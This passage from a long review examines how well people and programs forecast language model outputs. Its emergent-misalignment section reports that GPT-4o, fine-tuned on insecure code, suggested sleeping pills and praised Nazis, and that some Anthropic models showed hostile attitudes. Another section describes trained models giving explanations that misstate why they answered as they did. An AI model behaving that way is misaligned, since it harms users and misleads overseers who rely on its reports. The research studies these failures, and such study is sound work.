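| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence of the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The influential part of the passage, reworded by a language model | About 2 |
| The single most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Hong and Roth found the influential sentences and words with software that alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. Quoting the top sentence in a fixed template worked much better than having a language model turn the evidence into fluent prose, which was more pleasant to read but gave the forecaster no more information. Single words were nearly useless because they lacked context.

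Reasoning written before the answer was far more useful for predicting the model's answers than justifications written after it. The yes-or-no studies had found no such difference, either in Chen's work or in Hong and Roth's earlier tests with programs. This may be because the questions here shared a passage. A model that reasons step by step about a passage often mentions facts that matter for other questions about it, while a short justification covers only the first question.

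Hong and Roth tested whether a model's reasoning is especially useful for predicting that model by also using it to predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of forecasts about Llama by 24.0 points and forecasts about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

In one of their examples, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the model's reasoning, which included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A careful reader could have noticed this from the passage. The reasoning also nearly answers the follow-up question, which makes the correct forecast less impressive.

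Explanations of this kind still help forecasters predict what the model will say, but mainly by teaching them about the question. A forecaster who already knew the subject would gain less.

### Predicting the content of longer replies

Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to news summaries and medical advice. Because nobody can forecast a whole paragraph word for word, they split each explanation into separate points and counted how many the model followed in its next reply. Suppose a model explains that its summary of an article should include the key event and any official statements. A reader would then expect both in its summary of another article that contains them.

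In the part of the study that used human annotators, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries included 81 to 89% of the expected points, while its medical replies included only 51 to 59%. Small changes in a patient's message can call for different advice. In the paper's example, a model might advise someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to warm up longer and exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. An explanation of the first reply is little help in forecasting the second.

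These percentages come from six students who read the new replies and marked which points they contained. Nobody had to predict the replies beforehand, so the percentages don't measure how well people forecast. There was also no comparison without explanations, which matters especially for the news summaries, because nearly all of them mention the key event and a reader who had never seen an explanation would expect that too. The medical figures have a further problem, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

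### Training a model to explain itself

If a model's ordinary explanations are weak guides to its behaviour, developers could try to train it to write better ones, but they would need checked explanations to train it on. The August 2026 study *Would this change your answer?* used a program to produce these in large numbers. The program looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies, changed the prompt in various ways, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

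In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function, randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs Gemma got the range wrong, for example by saying 2 to 9. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently misled it.

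Even this well-tested explanation could mislead a forecaster. When a comment in the code explained what the two inputs do, Gemma still got the range wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 87% without it. A forecaster who knew that the names caused the mistake might have expected the comment to eliminate it.

The study trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations like this one. Other language models then read the trained models' explanations and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. Even a rough hint about what matters in a prompt helps a weak forecaster, but a strong one can often work that out from the conversation, so a correct explanation helps it little and believing a false one makes its predictions worse.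 All the forecasters were language models, so it is unclear whether human readers would be more like the weak ones or the strong ones.

A simpler test shows how training can produce explanations that sound honest without being informative. In each prompt, a user describes a quarrel from an online forum, asks whether the person who posted it was in the wrong, and adds their own opinion. The researchers ran each prompt with and without the opinion to see when it changed the model's answer, then asked the model to explain its answer.

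| Model | Blamed the opinion when it had changed the answer | Blamed the opinion when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model's explanations went from almost never mentioning the user's opinion to citing it as the reason for the answer nearly every time. They sounded more candid, but a reader still couldn't use them to predict whether the answer would change without the opinion. The larger model's explanations were somewhat informative, because they cited the opinion about twice as often when it had affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the larger model's conversations as an outside observer, attributed the answer to the opinion every time and so did no better than chance.

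The study also tested three tools that read a network's activations and give a forecaster clues about what the network is processing. None of them helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of a change to the prompt better than it could from the conversation alone. The clues usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In the one tool checked for this, the output stated outright that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect. Hong and Roth's participants had a similar difficulty with GPT-4's explanations, which were most helpful when they stated the rule that the next answer would follow.

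## Predicting how further training will change a model's outputs

Unlike the people in the tests described so far, a developer who is about to fine-tune a model has to forecast the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet. She can read the training examples and run the current model, but she needs to know how the fine-tuned model will answer prompts that may be unrelated to those examples. Fine-tuning can change these answers because it changes numbers in the network that the model uses for every subject. Training on examples about computer code can therefore alter its replies about history or marriage, and reading the examples doesn't show by how much.

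Chance also affects how a model turns out in training. Owain Evans, who directs the research organisation TruthfulAI, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026) that training the same model on the same data several times produces models that misbehave to different degrees. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the other half produce one that does so 10% of the time. Before the next model is trained, the best forecast is a 6% chance that any given answer from it will be harmful, but nobody can be more than 50% sure whether its rate will be 2% or 10%.

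### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues produced the best-known example of an unforeseen result in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In each training example, a user asks for code and the assistant provides code that has a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes suggested sleeping pills to users who said they were bored, and sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

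Betley and his co-authors called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want, and here the misbehaviour spread far beyond the subject of the training examples. *Nature* later accepted the work as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to the published referees' reports, fine-tuning on lists of numbers with sinister associations had a similar effect, but showing the model insecure code in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did not.

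The most informative variation for a forecaster changed only the users' requests. When the users asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class, the harmful answers on other subjects mostly disappeared. Two datasets with much the same code could therefore have very different effects. To predict this, a forecaster would have had to guess that the assistant's apparent motive mattered more than the code it wrote.

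Betley and his co-authors also asked researchers what they expected, without telling them the result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that respondents to this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, describes the respondents as experts and the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the organisers recorded their plan in advance.

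Asking people for a forecast before they know the result is much better than asking them afterwards whether it surprised them. But "did not expect" could describe a researcher who gave the result a 40% chance (a log loss of 0.92) or one who gave it 1% (a log loss of 4.61). The survey was also about a result that its organisers already had reason to find striking. One of the *Nature* referees calls it very surprising, but points out that it is only one of very many possible results about which training data leads to which behaviour. An expert who gives each of 100 strange outcomes a 1% chance will be surprised when one of them happens, even if the forecasts were well calibrated. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers didn't foresee this result, but it can't show how often they are wrong about fine-tuning in general.

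Developers have also failed in practice to predict the effects of their own training. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones, to measure what dangerous things a model could do without safeguards. To some degree, the models also showed hostile attitudes of their own, which Anthropic had not expected. Staff were already using the models in their work when this became known.

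### Would a theory have predicted it?

Some researchers think the result should not have surprised anyone. They rely on simulator theory, a 2022 idea that a language model learns to imitate the kinds of people and processes that produced its training text. The helpful assistant is one of many characters it can play. On this view, fine-tuning works roughly like updating on evidence. The new examples make the characters who would have written them more likely, so the model plays those characters more often.

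Several characters might slip security holes into code without saying so. An internet troll might do it for fun, a spy to get into a company's computers, and a teaching assistant to prepare an exercise. The troll would also give offensive answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about dinner parties, while the other two would mostly behave normally. Simulator theory therefore predicts that a model trained on such code will give a mixture of ordinary and appalling answers, which is what Betley and his co-authors found. It also explains why the effect mostly disappears when users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since a helpful assistant would supply that too.

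Evans gives a similar explanation. A personality that is malicious about Python code but ethical about everything else would be very odd and is probably rare in the model's training text, so a generally bad personality is an easier fit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this with measurements showing that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than one that confines the bad behaviour to the subject of the training data. But Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

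One objection to the claim that simulator theory predicted emergent misalignment is that a prediction counts only if someone recorded it beforehand. In January 2024, one supporter of the theory did warn that a model has already learned every kind of manipulation from its training text, and that training it on human ratings could bring this out. But the supporter was describing models rewarded for tricks that fool the raters, and didn't predict that training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis. Supporters also concede that nobody guided by the theory ran the experiment first, though it would have been easy to do.

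Simulator theory is also too loose to predict how often a model will give harmful answers. Suppose the troll gives them half the time and the other characters never do. If fine-tuning gives the troll a 20% share of the model's replies, 10% of all replies will be harmful, but if its share is 2%, only 1% will be. Nobody had measured that share in advance. And if the model had behaved perfectly on other subjects, a supporter of the theory could have said that it was playing the spy. The theory made the result more plausible than it seemed to most people, but someone who applied it carefully in 2024 would still have been very unsure what would happen.

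Betley and other researchers later fine-tuned a model to give bird names from an 1838 book, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. This could have been a fairer test of simulator theory, but its supporters again called the result unsurprising after seeing it. They could test whether the theory predicts such results by publishing probabilities for the outcomes of fine-tuning experiments that nobody has run yet.

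Another *Nature* referee was unimpressed for a different reason. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a network's activations controls whether a model refuses requests, so this referee argued that training on a narrow dataset could easily switch off refusals everywhere. That would explain why a model starts to help with crimes. It is less convincing for the dinner party example, where the user asked for nothing harmful and so gave the model nothing to refuse. The referee also made the argument after seeing the result, so, like the supporters' claims, it was not a forecast.

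### What exactly had to be forecast

How badly people missed this result depends on which version of it they should have foreseen. Betley and his co-authors used eight selected questions and 48 others that they had pre-registered. According to one referee of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, harmful answers were much less common on the pre-registered questions, at about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. A reader who commented on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, objects that selection affected all the headline results. Some tests, for instance, asked the model to answer in the format of Python code, which made them more like the training examples.

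The size of the dataset mattered as well. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers recalls that the effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so the team would quite likely have missed it with a smaller dataset. The correct forecast for this experiment therefore depends on details such as the number of training examples.

| Question for the forecaster | Result |
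|---|---|
| After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, will GPT-4o give harmful answers on other subjects? | Yes, sometimes |
| Will it do so after 2,000 examples? | Very weakly |
| Will it do so if the users in the examples asked for insecure code? | Mostly no |
| Will other models give harmful answers to well over 3% of the pre-registered questions? | No |

An expert who confidently answered no to all four would have been clearly wrong about the first and nearly right about the rest. But low rates don't make the result trivial. The reader who objected to the selected questions also argues that even 5% is surprising when the test questions are so different from the training examples. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* uses the 48 pre-registered questions because they are a less biased sample, and collects 15 answers to each. At a rate of 3%, about 22 of the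 720 answers would be harmful. A developer whose product has millions of users would badly want to know that beforehand.

People could also dispute whether a forecast was right, because a language model judged which answers were misaligned. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* compares the judge's original instructions with a revised version, and a *Nature* referee asked for a check against human judges. A forecaster asked for the exact rate of misaligned answers would have had to predict both the model's answers and how the judge would rate them.

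Later work suggests that the first question in the table is more important than the fourth. In his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1, and he told 80,000 Hours that other narrow datasets do cause the problem in weaker models. He suspects that insecure code affects weaker models less partly because they don't recognise why giving it to someone is dishonest. Anyone who had tested a small model first and assumed that a large one would behave the same way would have underestimated the danger.

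### Forecasts from the training data

A fair measure of forecasting skill needs many fine-tuning experiments, including ones with unremarkable results. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A typical question would be whether training GPT-4.1 on 1,000 replies that praise users' bad business ideas will make it seek more power.

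To resolve the forecasting questions, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and sampled 20 answers to each. Each multiple-choice question had exactly one misaligned option. The answer to a forecasting question is yes if the model chose misaligned options more often after training and the increase was both statistically significant and larger than the changes the same model shows after harmless fine-tuning. In the final test, the answer was yes in 95 of 426 cases (22%).

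A forecaster gets a definition of the misbehaviour with ten sample questions, 100 of the training examples, a description of the model that includes how often it already misbehaves, and the rule for resolving the question. The forecaster has no access to the fine-tuned model. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. The 17 leading models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. When each model forecast the effect of training on itself, the AUROC was 0.448. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison, because the models that forecast themselves were weaker than the other forecasters.

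They did much better by splitting the forecast into four numbers.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Base rate, $\alpha$ | How often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning experiments |
| Coherence, $\gamma$ | How consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this misbehaviour |
| Breadth, $B$ | The dataset's highest coherence score for any of the misbehaviours |
| Susceptibility, $b$ | How often the model chooses the misaligned option before training |

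The base rate and susceptibility are simple counts. For the other two, a language model with search tools samples the whole dataset and writes a report on any harmful patterns, and coherence scores are then assigned by a model that reads the report. A logistic regression, which is a standard way to turn several numbers into a probability, combines the four:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)}}$$

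Chen, Lee and colleagues chose the weights $w$ that gave the lowest log loss on 2,336 earlier cases, all from the 12 weaker models. They then tested the formula on the five strongest models and on datasets not used to fit it. In the results below, Inkling is an openly available language model, and the last row shows a constant forecast of 22%, the actual rate in the test.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
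|---|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| Four signals, given to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Inkling, trained on the outcomes of earlier cases | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, without that training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Always 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when it had the same four signals, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that predicting 22% for every case would have done better.

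The formula relies almost entirely on breadth, so the most useful thing to know about a dataset is whether it pushes a model towards any kind of bad behaviour. Whether it pushes towards the kind being forecast matters much less. This fits the view that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. Susceptibility was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.410 on its own.

The 426 cases are not fully independent, because they come from nine datasets, six of which are versions of one collection of ordinary conversations, UltraChat, with different amounts of flattery mixed in. Still, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when Chen, Lee and colleagues divided the models and datasets at random instead. Some of the increases were tiny, but the formula's AUROC rose to 0.832 when increases of less than two percentage points were excluded.

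Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted their formula to thousands of outcomes, and their work shows that the effects of fine-tuning are regular enough to forecast once somebody has collected such records. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted emergent misalignment before 2025, because they already knew about it and built ten of their datasets to produce it. All the forecasters were programs, so it is unclear how well people would have done with the same information.

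Chen, Lee and colleagues also tried to use the forecasts to clean training data. Their program forecast which misbehaviours a dataset would cause, and a language model then deleted examples that showed them. On 1,000 UltraChat conversations, this led to the smallest increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers for three of four models and tied for the smallest on the fourth. But the comparison with deleting the same number of conversations at random gave mixed results, so the forecasts may not explain the whole effect.

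The benefit was even less clear in open-ended conversations between GPT-4.1 and Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. Misalignment rose by 0.09 on the tool's scale after forecast-based cleaning and by 0.13 with no cleaning, and the error bars overlapped. A developer can learn something from such a forecast about how the model will answer multiple-choice questions, but can't yet rely on it to predict what the model will tell users.

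### Forecasting the results of experiments

Engineers make a related forecast whenever they decide whether a change to a training method is worth trying. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five language models on 269 such changes. The changes were to programs trained for tasks such as estimating taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. The models were given the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change, and had to predict the new score. This is easier in one respect than forecasting emergent misalignment, because the models were told which task the score would measure.

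The models correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen in 69 to 82% of cases. They were worse at predicting the size of the change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning its forecasts and the actual changes shared about half their variation. How well it forecast changes on one task was a poor guide to how well it forecast them on another. Its $R^2$ was 0.94 for spotting toxic comments but only 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

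Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When the actual improvement was two units, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But this pattern appears even in the best possible forecasts when some of the outcome is unpredictable, because the largest changes tend to be those where unforeseen factors also helped. A better check of calibration starts from the forecast and asks what happened next. If $s$ is the slope of the line that gives the average forecast for each outcome, the slope of the line that gives the average outcome for each forecast is

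$$\frac{R^2}{s} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 units. For the other four models, the average was between 0.62 and 0.72 units. All five forecast changes that were somewhat too large on average, even though they seemed too cautious about the most dramatic results. Judging researchers by their failure to expect emergent misalignment could mislead in the same way, since it starts from a dramatic result and looks back at the forecasts.

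## How much of the output is chance, wording or version

People may forecast a model badly because its answers vary. If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a perfect understanding of it is of limited use for forecasting. Its answer can change because it samples tokens at random, because the computer's arithmetic differs slightly between runs, because somebody words the question differently, or because the company has replaced the model. Only part of this variation excuses a bad forecast, since people could in principle learn how a model responds to wording, though they can't foresee a random draw.

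### Random draws

Sampling affects single answers much more than averages. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) asked GPT-4o each question from a PhD-level benchmark 100 times. On about 18% of the questions, the model was right in most runs but not all. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figure was about 11%.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, so randomness would hardly have affected a forecast of the average. But the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

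Chance matters even more when people forecast which of two models will do better on a question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the variation between runs from the variation between questions for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half that due to runs. Variances are the squares of these, so chance typically made up more than four fifths of the variance in the difference between two models' results. A forecaster who knew both models perfectly could explain less than a fifth of it.

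### Different outputs at temperature 0

A model's replies to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer may calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the much larger number, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

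The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software saves time by dividing up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their share of the work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines points out that the calculations give identical results when the whole batch is the same.

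Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the new software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

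At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks only if the top two are almost tied. The model therefore probably gave "Queens" and "New" nearly equal probabilities, and ordinary sampling would have split the replies much more evenly than 992 to 8. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also says that sampling adds far more variation than rounding does.

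Rounding can still matter in long replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead it into a different line of reasoning and affect its accuracy. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained very unreliable in multi-turn conversations at temperature 0, and attributed this to small differences that accumulate from one turn to the next.

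### Small changes of wording

A language model computes its next token from every token in the prompt, including the punctuation and the labels on answer options, without a separate step that first extracts the meaning. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analysed the scores that models turn into token probabilities and found that the template around a question influenced those scores more than the question did.

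*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with the worst wording of a prompt and about 55% with the best. If such results were typical, a forecaster would need to know exactly how a model responds to every phrase.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates at temperature 0. Gemma 2's accuracy on one science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under a common automatic grading method, which uses only the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. When they instead let the models reply freely and had another model judge the replies, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was only half a percentage point.

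Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of the answers. A model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of GPQA questions, which come from a very hard science benchmark. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while results on many single questions change. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, polite and commanding versions of a prompt likewise made little difference to average accuracy but significant differences on many individual questions.

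Even so, the 73% figure understates how consistent the models were, since one odd result in 12 is enough to spoil perfect agreement. The human checks gave a kappa of 0.81 between templates. For right-or-wrong results, this implies that any two templates led to the same result on at least 91% of questions on average, and on at least 84% for GPQA. Someone who knew how a model had done with one wording could forecast quite well how it would do with another.

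Answers seem to depend more on wording when a question has no correct answer. A model that can name the capital of France however you ask may have no settled answer to whether it enjoys parties. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, cites a study in which trivial changes, such as new labels for the options, could alter a model's answers more than 70% of the time.

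Wording counts as chance when the forecaster doesn't know it. Carlini's players and Hong and Roth's participants knew the question they were forecasting, so they can't excuse their errors by saying that another wording might have produced a different answer. A manager forecasting how a chatbot will answer customers doesn't know how they will phrase their questions, so for her, differences due to wording are as unpredictable as random draws.

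### New models under old names

A company can change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing its name. To find out how often this happens, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, addresses where a company offers a particular model to programmers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, but a large, sudden shift in their average suggests that the model or its software has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

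They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a month-long forecasting test has about a 7% chance of being affected by one, and a test that uses replies collected six months earlier has about a 35% chance. The rate varied widely between companies. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same.

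The method can't show how much the answers changed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, so the change was probably superficial. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that customers may therefore not get the model described in compliance documents.

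Some changes clearly matter. On three occasions in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Anyone forecasting its replies from those of the week before would have been relying on replies given under different instructions. An organiser can avoid this problem by collecting all the replies on one day, before asking for forecasts, although the forecasters' own experience may still come from an older version.

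### Estimating the noise ceiling

Repeated runs show how much of a forecaster's error chance could explain. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question the same way on a share $p$ of its runs, where $p$ is at least one half. The best forecast is always the more common answer, which is right with probability $p$. Two runs agree if both give the common answer or both give the rare one:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

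| Runs that give the more common answer (the best possible accuracy) | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

If the most common answer appears on 90% of runs, two runs agree only 82% of the time, and no forecaster can expect to be right more than 90% of the time. For that limit to be as low as 60% on every question, two runs would have to agree barely more often than two coin flips do.

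Real tests mix steady questions with unsteady ones. An organiser who runs every prompt just twice can still put limits on the ceiling. If two runs agree on a share $\bar a$ of the questions on average, and $\bar a$ is at least one half, then

$$\bar a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2\bar a-1}}{2}$$

The lower limit holds because a forecaster could copy the answer from another run and be right a fraction $\bar a$ of the time. The ceiling on accuracy equals this limit if the model's answers to some questions are coin flips and its answers to the rest never change. It equals the upper limit if the answers vary equally on every question. With 82% agreement, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%.

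More runs narrow this range, but a small number of runs makes a model look steadier than it is. If the model is split 50–50 on a question, the more common answer in ten runs has an average share of 62%. An organiser can avoid this overestimate by finding the more common answer in five of the runs and counting how often it appears in the other five. On average, this gives 50% for the evenly split question and about 89%, which is slightly too low, for a question with a true ceiling of 90%.

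If the target is correctness and the forecasts are probabilities, Wang's division of the variance gives the ceiling directly. Let $p_x$ be the chance that the model answers question $x$ correctly, and $m$ its average over all questions. Then

$$m(1-m) = \mathrm{Var}(p_x) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_x(1-p_x)\right]$$

The left side is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the average, and the last term is the best score anyone can expect. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and gets each of the others right on 40% of runs. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the constant forecast scores 0.21, while the best possible forecasts score 0.12. A forecaster who scores 0.13 predicts this model's successes nearly as well as anyone could, though 0.13 may not look impressive.

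Levy and colleagues, Mayne and colleagues, and *Would this change your answer?* ran prompts repeatedly, so they could separate forecasting errors from the model's randomness. But their forecasters were programs, not people.

The best case to check for human forecasters is Hong and Roth's test, in which participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers with 61 to 63% accuracy. Chance in GPT-4's output limits how accurate any forecaster can expect to be. It could account for nearly all of the participants' errors only if that limit was close to 63%, in which case two runs of GPT-4 would have agreed on no more than about 63% of the questions. Repeated runs of GPT-4 on the same questions would settle this, but another forecaster's score is also evidence of where the limit is. GPT-3.5, given GPT-4's explanations, would have been right about 81% of the time, even if coin flips replaced the forecasts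 it declined to make. The limit was therefore probably 80% or higher. People fell short of it by more than the difference in question sets is likely to explain.

Participants' 36% accuracy on questions that reversed a condition is even harder to explain by chance, because they would have been right about half the time if the model had answered at random.

### Replies that are more alike than expected

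Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models give surprisingly similar replies to creative requests, even though these seem the least predictable because they have no correct answer. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had each of 25 models reply to each request 50 times, at temperature 1. Software turned every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure, and identical replies score 1.

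In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

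Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In their tests, replies to the same request that expressed different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity is real, but a high score alone doesn't show that two replies contain the same idea.

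A forecaster can learn more from the ideas in the replies. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 note what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of these 750 replies and in 90.2% of the 2,150 replies that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models. Someone who forecast "a river" without knowing which model would reply would have been right at least four times out of five.

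Time is an unusually easy topic, though. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, and the replies about time were among the least varied. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the replies with an identifiable idea. That share fell to about 34% with the most effective rewordings, such as telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. A forecaster who names the most likely idea will therefore often be wrong, but will be right far more often than the huge number of possible metaphors would suggest.

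Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how much people's replies to the same requests vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Whether they are matters a great deal for Jiang's worry that chatbots will make human writing more uniform, but less for a forecaster, who needs to know only how often the models use the comparison. If models do repeat human clichés, people should find these replies fairly easy to predict.

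### Why wording varies more than content

If a model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms at 20 places in a reply, the reply has more than a million possible texts, all with the same meaning. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the best possible forecast of the full text would have been right 7.8% of the time, but every reply gave New York as Feynman's birthplace.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of variation by asking five models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature 0. These are some of the results for GPT-4o.

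| Task | Questions with the same answer in all ten runs | Questions with the same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a path ends where it started | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Put three objects in order | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Choose the funniest change to a band or film name | 95.2% | 0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

For the band and film names, GPT-4o never worded its reply to a question the same way in all ten runs, but it nearly always chose the same answer. In college mathematics, its answers varied too. Those problems take several steps, and a small difference in one step can change the result. Across the five models, Atil and colleagues found that answers tended to be less stable when replies were longer.

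GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. When a question has one correct answer, higher accuracy leaves less room for the answer to vary by chance. If a model is right on 95% of its runs, any two runs will give the same answer at least 90% of the time, however much the wording varies.

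## Programs and models as forecasters

GPT-4.1 forecast GPT-4's answers better than Hong and Roth's participants did when given the same kinds of question, so people probably missed something that could have helped them. Most other forecasting programs use information that people in these tests never had. Some use explanations or training datasets, as in the studies above. Others learn from thousands of the model's graded answers, from its other answers about the same case, or from its activations. If such a program does well, that information is useful, but people without it may still have forecast as well as they could.

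### Learning from a model's record

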